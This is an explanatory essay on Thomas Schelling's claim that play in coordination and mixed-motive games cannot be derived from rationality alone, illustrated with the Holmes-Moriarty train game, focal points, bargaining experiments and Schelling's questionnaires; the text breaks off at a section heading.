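# Schelling's argument that strategic conduct cannot be deduced by pure reasoning

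## Games, equilibria and the problem of several solutions

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others choose. Economists use it to analyse price wars and wage talks, and scholars of international politics use it to analyse arms races and deterrence. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) worked on such situations for most of his career. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that a theorist can work out only part of how people bargain, or try to act together, by reasoning alone.

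### Games, payoffs and equilibria

A game, in the technical sense, is any situation of the kind just described, and its participants are called "players" even when they are governments. Schelling distinguished games of strategy from games of skill and games of chance. When two drivers meet on a road wide enough for one, each has to guess what the other expects of him, which a roulette player never has to do.

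A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005) that if one player has two options and the other has three, there are six possible outcomes. Each outcome has a payoff for each player, and these are usually written in a table, the payoff matrix, with one player's options as rows and the other's as columns. In *Game Theory* (2010), Schelling considered the matrix an accounting device, but he also thought it was probably game theory's greatest contribution to social science and compared it to the equals sign in algebra.

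In a small game from the economist Roger Myerson, two people must decide independently whether to approach each other in a friendly or an aggressive way. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2 friendly | Player 2 aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 friendly** | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| **Player 1 aggressive** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

A Nash equilibrium, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing his own choice alone. To find the equilibria, go through the cells and ask whether anybody would want to move. If both are friendly, a player who switches to aggression drops from 50 to 40, so nobody switches. If both are aggressive, a player who switches to friendliness drops from 20 to 0, so nobody switches there either. The two remaining cells fail the test. (There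 is also an equilibrium in random choices, where each player is friendly with probability 2/3.)

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the standard reason for focusing on equilibria. Suppose a theorist publishes a prediction of how everyone will play, and everyone believes it. If the prediction is not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so believing the prediction gives that player a reason to make it false. An equilibrium gives no player such a reason. If a game has exactly one equilibrium, rational players who all expect the same thing must expect that equilibrium.

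A change to one number gives a game like that. Let the payoff for being aggressive towards a friendly partner go up from 40 to 60:

| | Player 2 friendly | Player 2 aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 friendly** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **Player 1 aggressive** | 60, 0 | 20, 20 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Aggression now gives a higher payoff whether the other player is friendly (60 against 50) or aggressive (20 against 0), so mutual aggression is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual friendliness. The game also illustrates the difference between a normative theory, which is about how players should choose, and a descriptive theory, which is about how they do choose. If a normative theory holds that each player should get the highest payoff he can, it implies that both should be aggressive. If a third of the people who play are friendly, a descriptive theory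 that predicted none would be has failed, but the normative conclusion is unaffected.

### Pure conflict, and why it helps to be random

A zero-sum game is one in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The founders of game theory, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, illustrated it with a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story, which Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, quotes in full. Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent. His enemy Professor Moriarty sees him leave and can hire a special train to overtake him. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. Each man must pick a station without knowing the other's pick, and if they end up on the same platform Moriarty will kill Holmes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave Moriarty these payoffs (Holmes's are the same with the sign reversed):

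| | Holmes: Dover | Holmes: Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty: Dover** | 100 | 0 |
| **Moriarty: Canterbury** | −50 | 100 |

No cell is an equilibrium. If both men are bound for Dover, Holmes wants to get off at Canterbury. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury, Moriarty wants to get off there too. Holmes would then rather go on to Dover, and Moriarty would want to follow him. Moriarty can follow any reasoning that leads Holmes to a particular station, so he will be waiting for Holmes there.

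Holmes can escape this circular reasoning by choosing at random. Suppose he goes to Dover with probability *p*. Moriarty's expected payoff is then 100*p* if he goes to Dover, and −50*p* + 100(1 − *p*), or 100 − 150*p*, if he stops at Canterbury. Holmes wants to make the larger of these two numbers as small as possible, so he sets 100*p* = 100 − 150*p*, which gives *p* = 0.4. Moriarty's expected payoff is then 40 at either station. By the same method, Moriarty should choose Dover with probability 0.6, which guarantees him an expected payoff of at least 40. Each player is using a minimax strategy, the one whose worst expected result is the least bad.

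Knowing Holmes's habits perfectly, or even the probability of 0.4, doesn't help Moriarty. Both stations are worth the same to him, and the only other useful information is the result of a random draw that Holmes himself can't predict. *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes*, in Scientific American, makes the same point with rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit any pattern once he spots it.

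The odds matter as well as the randomness, because minimax play limits Holmes's average loss to 40 even against Moriarty's best reply. The magazine compares minimax play with both men flipping fair coins, and finds that Holmes survives 52% of the time instead of 50%. But in payoffs, Holmes does slightly better when both flip coins, losing 37.5 on average instead of 40, because survival at Canterbury is worth less to him than escape from Dover. However, nothing makes Moriarty flip a coin. If Holmes flips one, Moriarty can go to Dover every time and gain 50 on average.

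Von Neumann proved in 1928 that such a guarantee always exists. *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem*, from Theorem of the Day, states that in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the most that one player can guarantee himself in expected gain equals the least to which the other can hold his expected loss, and that each has a strategy, possibly a random one, that achieves it. Together, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Some zero-sum games have several equilibria, but this isn't a problem, because each player's expected payoff is the same in all of them and a strategy from one works just as well against a strategy from another. As Schelling observed, a minimax player doesn't need to know who his opponent is, or even whether there is one.

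(In Conan Doyle's story Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches the special train rush past. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that he was nevertheless "as good as 48% dead" when he left London. Carter objects, rightly, that 48% is the chance of his death before anyone has drawn lots. Afterwards he is either dead or not.)

### The same two men with other payoffs

Schelling kept Holmes and Moriarty on separate trains, unable to communicate, and varied what they stood to win. He gave no numbers, but small ones are enough for an example.

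If Holmes wins a prize when he and Moriarty get off at different stations, and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, they are in pure conflict, as before. Each can choose his station by flipping a fair coin and need not think any further about the other.

Suppose that both win a prize if they get off at the same station, whichever it is. This is a pure coordination game, in which the players rank the outcomes in the same order and need only coordinate their choices. Holmes's payoff is listed first.

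| | Moriarty: Canterbury | Moriarty: Dover |
|---|---|---|
| **Holmes: Canterbury** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Holmes: Dover** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Finally, suppose that both still win only if they meet, but Holmes gains more from meeting at Canterbury and Moriarty gains more from meeting at Dover. Schelling calls this a mixed-motive game, one in which the players share some interests and conflict on others.

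| | Moriarty: Canterbury | Moriarty: Dover |
|---|---|---|
| **Holmes: Canterbury** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Holmes: Dover** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

He also drew the distinction geometrically, plotting each outcome as a point with one player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. In pure conflict all the points lie on a falling line, and in pure coordination they lie on a rising one. A mixed-motive game has at least one pair of points joined by a rising line and at least one pair joined by a falling line. In the last table, moving from missing each other to meeting at Canterbury benefits both men, while moving the meeting from Canterbury to Dover helps Moriarty at Holmes's expense.

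Most of the conflicts that interested Schelling were of this mixed sort, such as strikes, threats of war, blackmail, traffic jams and the management of one's own children. He complained that English has "partner" for one extreme and "opponent" for the other, but no good word for the relation in between. In the preface to the 1980 edition, he recalled a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had been a defence minister in Britain's Labour government. Strachey had always known that conflict and common interest could exist side by side, but until he read the book he had thought they were separable and had not seen that both could be built into a single situation.

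Pure coordination, by contrast, looked too easy. Luce and Raiffa set it aside as trivial in their standard survey of the field, *Games and Decisions* (1957), arguing that players with identical preferences amount to a single individual. That is right if Holmes can send a telegram, but otherwise there are two individuals on two trains, and each has to guess what the other is guessing about him.

### Too many solutions

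The coordination table has two equilibria, one at Canterbury and one at Dover. Neither man gains by changing his choice alone in either one, and both have the same payoffs. Swapping the station names leaves every number unchanged, so any argument from the payoffs for Canterbury is an equally good argument for Dover. Advising Holmes to "play your part in an equilibrium" therefore doesn't help him decide where to get off.

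Randomising helped against an enemy, but it doesn't solve this problem. There is a third equilibrium in which both men flip fair coins, and in it they miss each other half the time. The mixed-motive table has a random equilibrium too. Holmes chooses Canterbury with probability 2/3 and Moriarty chooses it with probability 1/3, so they meet only four times in nine, and each expects a payoff of 2/3. Both would do better by giving in, because a man who meets the other at the station he likes less still gets 1. The payoffs give both men a reason to avoid the random equilibrium, but don't determine which of them should give in.

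The gap can be much wider when the stakes are higher. Myerson describes two people who can each claim a valuable object or defer to the other. A lone claimant gets the object, worth 99. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. Anyone who defers gets nothing. In one equilibrium the first person claims and the second defers, and in another the roles are reversed. In the remaining equilibrium each claims with probability 0.99, so they fight about 98% of the time and both have an expected gain of zero. Myerson interprets the first two equilibria as ownership, although the payoffs do not determine who the owner is, and the third as a state in which property rights are ill-defined.

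Rational players can end up in one equilibrium even when another would be better for everybody. In Myerson's table of friendly and aggressive approaches, both players get 50 in one equilibrium and 20 in the other. Some economists have suggested ruling out any equilibrium that is worse for everybody than another one, but Myerson resists this rule. He imagines two islands whose inhabitants pair off to play this game every day. Everybody expects friendliness on the first island and aggression on the second. The people on the second island are just as rational as those on the first, but any of them who tries being friendly on his own gets 0 instead of 20. The rule therefore fails as a description of what must happen. It is more attractive as advice to two people who have no history together, but even then it rules out neither of Holmes and Moriarty's meeting places, since neither place is worse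 for both of them.

Game theorists call this difficulty equilibrium selection: the problem of saying which of several equilibria players will choose, or should.

### Where the book came from

Schelling came to these questions from practical negotiation. He joined the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe, in 1948, worked in Denmark and Paris, and then reviewed foreign aid proposals for the White House before taking a post at Yale in 1953 (Fontaine 2024, *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*). Game theory was then better developed for two-person zero-sum games, which rested on von Neumann's theorem, than for all other games, whose theory Luce and Raiffa called "conceptually difficult and not fully satisfactory". Nash had already defined his equilibrium, but Myerson recounts that most work in the 1950s dealt with how much each coalition of players could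 secure for itself, and left out the timing and information that matter so much in actual bargaining. Schelling wrote his book in pieces. "An Essay on Bargaining" appeared in an economics journal in 1956, and papers on limited war and on a "reorientation of game theory" followed in 1957 and 1958. By then he was working with the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute with a large nuclear strategy programme, where he wrote most of the essays. The opening chapter began as a conference paper in April 1959. In 2005 he shared the Nobel prize in economics with the mathematician Robert Aumann.

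Schelling argues in the book that when a game has several equilibria, we cannot deduce how people will play it, or even how they ought to, from the payoffs and the players' rationality alone, so part of the answer has to come from observation. Theorists have disputed this claim ever since.

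## Schelling's claim and its premises

Schelling made two claims about the need for observation. The weak claim is that how people play is an empirical matter. Vincent Crawford's *Theory and experiment in the analysis of strategic interaction* describes an experiment by Rosemarie Nagel that illustrates this claim. Each player named a number from 0 to 100, and the prize went to whoever came closest to a fixed fraction of the average. If the fraction is one half, the target can't exceed 50, so a guess above 50 never does better than 50. If nobody guesses above 50, a guess above 25 never does better than 25, and so on down to 0, which is the only equilibrium. Nagel's subjects never chose 0, and most of them stopped after one to three of these steps. The equilibrium prediction failed, but a theorist can still reply that the reasoning was sound and the subjects didn't take it far enough.

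Schelling's strong claim is about players who take every argument as far as it goes. He wrote that even the principles of successful play "cannot be derived by purely analytical means from a priori considerations", that is, from axioms about rational players. If Holmes and Moriarty both win by getting off at the same station, the step-by-step elimination that leads to 0 in the guessing game rules out neither Canterbury nor Dover, however clever the two men are and even if each knows how clever the other is. Each station is the right choice for a man who expects the other man to get off there. Crawford (2019), in *Experiments on Cognition, Communication, Coordination, and Cooperation in Relationships*, makes the general point that in most games that interest economists, common knowledge of the players' rationality restricts their behaviour little or not at all. Common knowledge here means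 that all the players know they are all rational, all know that all know it, and so on.

More intelligence would have taken Nagel's subjects closer to 0. It would not tell Holmes where to get off.

### The argument

Schelling argued for the strong claim at several points in his fourth and sixth chapters, without ever setting it out as a list. As a list, it looks like this:

1. In a zero-sum game, a player can make himself independent of how the other reads him. In a game where the players need to fit their choices together, he cannot do so without loss.
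2. To succeed in such a game, the players' expectations have to meet on one of several outcomes, and the payoffs do not single it out.
3. Expectations meet through details outside the payoffs.
4. Which details two given players will both recognise is a fact about those players, and no axiom of rationality settles it.
5. A normative theory must give advice at least as good as what players can manage without it.

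Therefore normative theory has an empirical part.

### What it costs to be unreadable

In Schelling's simplest case, one person picks a card from a pack and another has to guess it. If the first wants the guess to fail, he can pick at random, and even the best psychologist in the world could do no better than one chance in 52. If he wants the guess to succeed, picking at random prevents the other from using anything they have in common to guess the card.

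Holmes can still make himself independent of Moriarty in the second case, but he gives up part of what he could gain by coordinating. When each wins 1 by meeting, Holmes can flip a coin and collect 1/2 on average, whatever Moriarty does or thinks. With *n* options, as Crawford notes, a player who ignores their labels (the names, positions and associations that have no effect on the payoffs) gets 1/*n* regardless of his partner's behaviour. In the version where Holmes gains 2 from meeting at Canterbury and 1 from meeting at Dover, he can choose Canterbury with probability 1/3. He then expects 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 if Moriarty is at Canterbury and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 if Moriarty is at Dover, which is less than the 1 he would get by giving in and meeting Moriarty at Dover.

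Schelling made the same comparison with chess. In chess, it makes no difference whether the pieces look like horses and castles or like hamburger buns, or whether the players share a language. If such details did matter, they would put one player at a disadvantage, and that player would try to cancel their influence. Schelling then changed the rules so that players score for the pieces they have left at the end and the squares they occupy, as well as for captures. Both therefore lose if many pieces are captured on each side. Neither knows which squares and pieces the other values most, and moves are timed, so the players can't stop the game to talk. In this version, the game's name, such as "war" or "gold rush", and the map under the squares may well matter, because the players can use them to find limits that spare both sides heavy losses.

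A player in the altered game also cannot protect himself by refusing to listen. Schelling compared him to a man who has received a letter. The sender assumes that the man will open it and acts accordingly, so the man gains nothing by leaving it sealed.

Schelling restricted this claim to games outside pure conflict in which the players are unsure which outcomes are efficient and need to accommodate each other to reach one. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. The claim doesn't hold in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where aggression gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so he does no worse by ignoring how the other interprets him.

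Flipping a coin can also help people coordinate. In another of Schelling's examples, two people sitting at the North and East sides of a card table must move to a second table oriented the same way. Each chooses a seat without telling the other. If they end up in adjacent seats, each wins a dollar, and whoever is on the other's right gets a premium of two dollars more. No pair of fixed choices is stable, since one of the two always wants to move. Schelling's solution is for each to think of the seat he would take if there were no premium, and then flip a coin between that seat and the one facing it. If North thinks of the North seat and East of the East seat, they always end up side by side and each expects two dollars, against one dollar if both choose entirely at random. The coin gives each an equal chance of the premium, but the method works only because the two have already used the names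 of the seats to coordinate.

### Details outside the payoffs

A player who can't choose independently of the other has to form an expectation about what the other will do, and there may be a great many possibilities. Schelling imagined one player in Cincinnati and another in San Francisco, each with a map of the United States. Each draws a line across the country, and they get nothing unless they draw the same line. If they do, each earns a reward for the part that contains his city, based on a vague formula that covers land, people and industry and may differ between the two. Every possible line is an equilibrium, since a player who departs from it alone gets nothing. Because neither knows how the other values the land, they can't even look for the line that divides the value equally.

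(John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten later tried to build a theory that picks out one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. Crawford calls their 1988 book probably the high-water mark of the ambition to predict behaviour entirely by theory, and Schelling probably the most important critic of that ambition.)

The players have a map showing rivers and state borders. Schelling thought they would use it to find a focal point, an outcome on which their expectations converge because each expects the other to see it as obvious. His informal questionnaires suggested that people often manage this even when they would be very unlikely to succeed by chance.

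To isolate the effect of labels, Schelling drew a table with five rows and five columns. Both players win 1 if the row and column they pick meet on the diagonal, and nothing otherwise. He argued that the labelling of rows and columns can affect the outcome, because drawing the table gives it a first, a middle and a last row. He was rejecting an extension of Luce and Raiffa's proposal, made for a related class of games, that the labelling of the players should make no difference. If the table has infinitely many rows, the game is mathematically the same as one in which both players try to name the same positive number. But Schelling observed that people who play it as a table are less inclined to choose positions 3, 7 or 13, because these are favourites only as numbers.

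Crawford calls a principle of coordination structural if it depends only on the players, their options, their information and their payoffs, and contextual if it also depends on the game's presentation or social setting. Game theorists have traditionally studied structural principles, a focus he attributes to custom rather than logic.

Alvin Roth and his collaborators tested whether structure is enough to predict behaviour in a series of bargaining experiments, which Crawford reviews. Two people had to divide 100 lottery tickets before a deadline. Each ticket gave its holder a one per cent chance of winning a prize, typically $5 for one person and $20 for the other. If they failed to agree, neither got anything. An equal division gives each person 50 tickets, while equalizing their expected winnings in money gives 80 to the person with the smaller prize. When both knew both prizes, the average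 agreement was about halfway between these two divisions.

Roth's team then put the prizes in chips, which the players could later exchange for money in private. Both players knew how many chips the other stood to win, but not what the other's chips were worth. Information about chips now played the role that information about money had played before, so the two games had the same structure, and any theory that uses structure alone must predict the same agreements in both. But agreements in the chip version averaged close to 50–50. The players evidently considered equal money, but not equal chips, a standard worth appealing to.

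A further experiment suggests that these people didn't simply care about fairness, which would have meant that money belonged in the payoffs all along. In some pairs, only the player with the $20 prize knew both prizes, and his partner was aware of this. He usually kept quiet about his prize. Many of the partners voiced suspicions, and most of them settled for half the tickets anyway. This is hard to explain if both were just trying to be fair, but it makes sense if the equal split was the only standard that both could apply with what they knew, and the partner was afraid of ending up with nothing. Talks broke down in 8% to 33% of cases, most often when both players knew enough to apply more than one standard, or when they weren't sure what the other knew.

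Myerson points out that such details can guide people without changing what they want. Someone who moved from his friendly island to his aggressive one would keep the same preferences but rationally behave differently. However, in tacit bargaining, where players must settle on terms without full communication, *Focal Points and Payoff Information* found that cues outside the payoffs had only small effects on coordination. They helped more when players lacked exact information about the payoffs, though still less than in games without a conflict of interest. Premise 3 is therefore better supported in pure coordination than in bargaining, although Roth's results show that it holds in some bargaining too.

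### Hints, jokes and inkblots

Schelling denied that players can work out by reason alone which detail to use. If they could, deduction might still be enough. He thought that people lost on a circular plain might naturally go to the centre to find each other. If the area has an irregular shape, two mathematicians might both go to its centre of gravity, where nobody else would think of going. Another pair may be just as rational as the mathematicians but have different knowledge and different expectations of each other.

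Schelling described the players as taking a hint, which he thought fundamentally different from decoding a message or solving a mathematical problem. To take a hint is to discover a message that someone has planted in a situation because he believes you share certain associations with him. Suppose two men at an auction realise that bidding against each other is costing them both money, but neither wants to be caught colluding. One lets a lot go. If the other takes this as an offer to take turns, they both save money from then on. Neither can work out from the value of the lots whether the second man will take it that way.

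Schelling wrote that without evidence we can no more deduce what understandings two players will reach than we can prove by formal deduction that a joke must be funny. However thoroughly you analyse how a joke is built, you have to tell it to somebody to find out if it is funny, and it may fail with the next audience. Whether an outcome is a focal point likewise depends on the people looking for one as well as on the outcome itself.

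Schelling's other comparison, with an inkblot, reflects the fact that a focal point requires two people, whereas one person can find a joke funny alone. Two people look at the same blot, and each tries to name the picture that the other will name. A payoff table for this game would have a row and a column for every picture that anybody might see in the blot, with the same prize for every match, so nothing in the table would favour a bat over a map of Africa. We can find out whether the two can still match only by letting them try. If they succeed, they have done better than a purely deductive theory would predict.

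A theorist can solve a zero-sum game alone, because minimax turns it into two separate decisions and he can take each side in turn. He can't do this with the inkblot game, where the question is what two minds can communicate to each other. "It takes at least two people to test that," Schelling wrote. He added that two analysts could do it, but only by serving as subjects in their own experiment. Their training in game theory wouldn't help them see the same picture. If they did see the same one, they would have learned something about two game theorists that might not be true of other people.

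Later formal work gives some support to premise 4. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) assigns each equilibrium a salience score, a measure of how much it stands out to a player, and defines the focal point as the equilibrium with the highest score. To guarantee a single focal point, one has to assume that the players have the same scores, transform them in the same order-preserving way and break ties by the same conventions. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008) start from a frame, which records which options the players see as alike, and then use a "meta-norm", a rule not specific to the game, to select among the choices consistent with that frame. Perhaps one can defend such a rule as rational, but it is harder to see how one could defend the frame that way, since it depends on what the players happen to notice.

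### What good advice has to achieve

Premise 5 moves the argument from how players succeed to how they should play. A normative theory, Schelling wrote, must produce strategies "at least as good as what people can do without them". Suppose that two friends playing the card game match one time in five. If they followed a theory that required them to ignore suits and numbers and pick at random, they would match only one time in 52. Schelling concluded that players ought to take such details into account, not just that they do. This applies even to a player whom the details disadvantage, if he can see that the other will rationally expect him to go along.

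Schelling's laboratory example was an experiment by Merrill Flood, whose subjects played the same two-by-two game a hundred times without talking. They could win only by cooperating on a particular cell of the table in each round. Different cells favoured different players, so they had to settle on a pattern of alternation to share the winnings. They could propose a pattern only by starting to play it, and each misunderstanding cost both players money. Schelling granted that a formal theory of communication might be used to derive the least that rational players should achieve in such a game. But he argued that only an experiment could show whether they can do better, and that if they can, advising them to aim for the minimum would be a mistake.

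Pure reasoning is enough to show that Holmes should go where he expects Moriarty to go. A defender of pure theory might say that forming the expectation is a matter of applying the theory, and that decision theory doesn't become an empirical science because a farmer has to look at the forecast before deciding whether to sow. But the rain doesn't depend on what the farmer expects, whereas Moriarty's choice depends on what he thinks Holmes expects. If each man only knows to go where he expects the other to go, neither knows where that is. More useful advice would be about which expectations are likely to coincide. For instance, people tend to look for an option that is the only one of its kind, and we learn that from cases. Anyone who reserves the word "theory" for the first piece of advice has to accept that people can't learn from theory alone how to play these games well.

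Schelling's claim does not imply that the players are irrational. *Finding the key*, a paper in the *Journal of Economic Psychology* that reconstructs his account, argues that it offers a sound theory of how rational players solve coordination problems, and that its underlying philosophy is pragmatic rather than deductive.

### Is this just the problem of several equilibria?

The five premises go beyond the fact that many games have several equilibria, which game theorists already knew. If people matched only one time in 52 at the card game, however hard they tried, the game would still have 52 equilibria, one for each card. The best advice would then be to pick any card, and a theorist could work that out by reasoning alone. In reality, it may be better to pick a particular card, such as the ace of spades, if enough people think of it. The equilibria are the same in both cases, so a list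 of them can't explain why the advice differs.

Roth's experiments support a similar point. His money game and his chip game had the same structure and therefore the same equilibria, but people reached systematically different agreements in them. Someone who knew only that each game had several equilibria would have had no reason to expect this difference.

The objection is right that the argument depends on the players having several ways to fit their choices together. Where reasoning leaves only one outcome, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the strong claim does not apply, though the weak claim still does, as Nagel's subjects showed.

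### Would a complete psychology be enough?

If there is a fact about which station Holmes and Moriarty will both think of, somebody who knew everything about how the two men perceive, remember and associate could presumably calculate it. Schelling sometimes seems to deny even this, as when he writes that an analyst cannot infer by purely formal analysis "what can pass between two centers of consciousness". If he meant that even a complete description of two minds would not make the calculation possible, he gave no good argument for it. But he didn't need so strong a claim. The calculation would have to start from an enormous number of findings about two particular men. Its premises would therefore come from psychology, whereas the claim Schelling disputes is that axioms of rationality are enough.

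Schelling was hopeful about psychology. He imagined a machine like a lie detector that would show on a meter how strongly a bargainer reacts as a pointer moves over the possible agreements. Two bargainers would each see both meters and know that the other saw them too. Schelling asked whether their reactions would peak at the same agreement. He also suggested testing each bargainer alone for comparison. If the peaks moved once the bargainers could see each other's meters, then even perfect knowledge of how each reacts alone would not be enough to predict the agreement, and a complete psychology would have to cover the pair. Nobody had carried out this experiment.

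Schelling guessed that players would often be unable to keep their attention off certain outcomes, even ones that were bad for them. He supported this with an observation about football from a book by the psychologist Kurt Koffka. Footballers shooting at a large goal hit the goalkeeper more often than chance would explain, because he is the most prominent thing in it and draws their eyes, though they can learn to direct their attention elsewhere. If bargainers are like this, it is an important fact about bargaining, but one could reason about perfectly rational players for a very long time without discovering it.

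### Can the theorist consult himself?

Schelling ruled out introspection, in which a theorist asks himself what seems obvious, along with the axiomatic method. This is a little surprising, because his book is full of thought experiments. He did notice the habit in other theorists, remarking that much of the theorising about limited war at the time seemed to rest on "implicit experimental games played introspectively".

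Introspection is a kind of observation, with a sample of one. It works well when the theorist resembles the players. For example, most people could probably guess whether "heads" or "tails" is the more popular choice. But introspection led Schelling to a wrong prediction about one of his own questions. He wrote it to show how hard it is to agree on the winner of an election when two candidates are tied for first place. Sixteen of his 18 respondents voted for the same man, apparently because his name came earlier on the list.

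Sometimes the theorist lacks a detail that the players have. Crawford reports that when Mehta, Starmer and Sugden asked people to match one another on a day of the year, almost a fifth wrote down 10 December, the date of the experiment. A theorist considering the question in June might well guess Christmas Day, the most popular answer, but would be unlikely to think of 10 December. Schelling also warned against assuming that players perceive everything an analyst does. He suspected that many elegant mathematical properties of games guide only those players who take each other to be mathematicians.

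The difficulty is greatest when the opponent is unlike oneself. In Schelling's example, the father of a kidnapped boy won't learn much about the kidnapper's lowest price by asking what his own would be. A British officer in Kenya may not be able to tell by introspection how severe a penalty it would take to deter him if he were a Mau Mau fighter. These examples are about values rather than focal points, but introspection is also a poor guide to what such an opponent finds obvious.

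### What Schelling kept

Schelling kept the assumption of rational behaviour, which he called "a productive one" in his first chapter. He didn't think it was necessarily closer to the truth than other approaches, but it let a theorist put his own reasoning in place of the players' and discard any course of action that failed to meet standards of consistency. The theorist could judge afterwards whether the resulting theory was a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature. Schelling used the assumption extensively, for example to show how a player can gain by binding himself in advance.

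Schelling concluded only that "some essential part" of the study of mixed-motive games is necessarily empirical, especially where communication is imperfect, where the players don't know each other's values, or where they reach an outcome through a series of moves. He didn't say that players always find an obvious answer. He also thought that logic helps even in pure coordination. When people try to name the same positive number, the most common choice is 1, and there is a good argument for it because there are too many favourite numbers to choose between but only one smallest number. Usually, though, he thought logic was of no use until the players had used their imagination to find a clue to reason from.

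Schelling still held much the same view half a century later. He wrote that game theory mainly helps identify situations in which interdependent decisions are a problem, and that the solutions often require drawing on the social sciences. Larrouy (2023), in *Schelling's Reorientation of Game Theory*, reads his work as a call to open game theory to psychology, sociology, history and law.

By 1960 Schelling had a list of experiments in mind, most of them using board games in which both sides lose if they fight too hard. He wanted to test whether players avoid ruining each other more often when they can talk freely, when they can communicate only through their moves, or when one of them can send messages but hardly receive any. He also wanted to test whether two novices do better than a novice and a veteran, and whether a mediator with a stake in the result can help. He wasn't certain that the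 results would add up to general laws, but he thought they might at least refute some that people already believed. He didn't think a laboratory could simulate a war. But he thought that without evidence nobody could say with confidence whether rational players would find it easier to limit a war in Southeast Asia, fought with conventional and atomic weapons, or one on the moon against an unknown enemy with strange bacterial weapons.

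## Focal points, with and without a conflict of interest

Schelling had already tried simpler experiments using questionnaires, and economists have since repeated and extended them in laboratories. These experiments bear on his premises that players' expectations converge through details outside the payoffs (premise 3) and that which details work depends on the particular players (premise 4).

### What makes an outcome focal

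Suppose a man and his wife lose each other in a department store and haven't agreed where to meet. It isn't enough for him to ask where he would go in her place, because she is trying to go wherever he goes. Schelling thought they would probably find each other anyway, since both may think of a place so obvious that each is sure it is obvious to the other. That place would be their focal point.

An equilibrium is a focal point if each player expects the others to play their parts in it because they all notice some feature that sets it apart from the other equilibria. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) use much the same definition in their review of the experiments, *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*.

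A focal point depends on uniqueness as well as prominence. Schelling gave people a map and asked where they would go to meet somebody who had parachuted into the same area with the same map. Houses may be more prominent than crossroads, but if the map has three similar houses, two people who both head for a house have only one chance in three of meeting. People went to the crossroads when the map had many houses and one crossroads, and most went to the house when it had many crossroads and one house. In one trial with a single house, the eleven people who chose it all met, while the other four each chose a different crossroads.

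The focal point can also be a poor outcome for everybody. If the two parachutists land close together and far from the only house, they would do best to meet somewhere between them, but without a radio they may both have to walk to the house. The focal point can also be unfair. If one lands beside the house, the other does all the walking. In another version, one parachutist, A, knew where the other, B, had landed, but B didn't know where A was. Almost everyone in A's position resigned themselves to walking the whole way, and most of those in B's position stayed where they were.

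Sometimes the feature that stands out is in the payoffs themselves, such as an equal division or the largest total. Isoni and colleagues call an outcome that players select by its payoffs a payoff-based focal point, and one selected by names, positions or other labels a label-based focal point. Payoff-based focal points are harder to test for, because someone who proposes an equal split may expect his partner to think of it or may simply like equality. Hardly anybody likes the word "heads" enough to give up money for it, so people who settle on heads are probably using it to coordinate. Most later experiments have therefore kept the payoffs fixed and varied the labels.

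### Schelling's questionnaires

Schelling asked people a series of questions in which they would succeed only by giving the same answer as a partner, or as everybody else. These were some of the results:

| Task | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | Upper left corner | 24 of 41 |
| Name any amount of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
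| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
| Vote for a winner, knowing the first-round votes | The leader of the first round | 20 of 22 |
| Choose a meeting place on a map | The bridge | 7 of 8 |

He also asked them where they would go to meet someone in New York City if they could not arrange a place. More than half chose Grand Central Station, most of them the information booth. When he asked them to name the time of the meeting, to the minute, nearly all said noon.

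Schelling called this an "unscientific sample". The groups were small, and the answers of eight people given a map can't establish much. He also suspected that the New York answer reflected his respondents' location in New Haven, Connecticut, where trains to New York run to Grand Central. People who normally arrive by air or from New Jersey might have chosen somewhere else.

The lack of a comparison group is a more serious weakness. Schelling reported no results from people who were asked to say "heads" or "tails" with no partner to match. If 36 out of 42 of them would have said "heads" anyway, the people in his sample could have matched without thinking about their partners. His questionnaires are decent evidence that people can match, but they don't show how people do it.

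### Measuring agreement

The number of people who give the most common answer is not quite the right measure of success, since two people who both say "tails" have also matched. The agreement rate is the chance that two independently drawn players give the same answer. If a fraction *p*₁ of the players give the first answer, *p*₂ the second and so on, it is

*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …

because two players both give the first answer with probability *p*₁ × *p*₁, both give the second with probability *p*₂ × *p*₂, and so on. For heads and tails, this is (36/42)² + (6/42)² ≈ 0.735 + 0.020, or about 0.755. To draw two different people from Schelling's sample, you have only 41 to choose from the second time, which gives (36 × 35 + 6 × 5)/(42 × 41) ≈ 0.749. Either way, two of his respondents would match about three times in four, compared with half the time if they flipped coins.

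Matches on the corner of the grid alone contribute (24/41)² ≈ 0.34 to the agreement rate. That is less than half the rate for heads and tails, but more than five times the one-in-sixteen rate expected from random ticks.

When the players have different roles, the formula multiplies each answer's share in one role by its share in the other. If a fraction *p*₁ of the A's and *q*₁ of the B's give the first answer, an A and a B both give it with probability *p*₁*q*₁.

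### When a match favours one side

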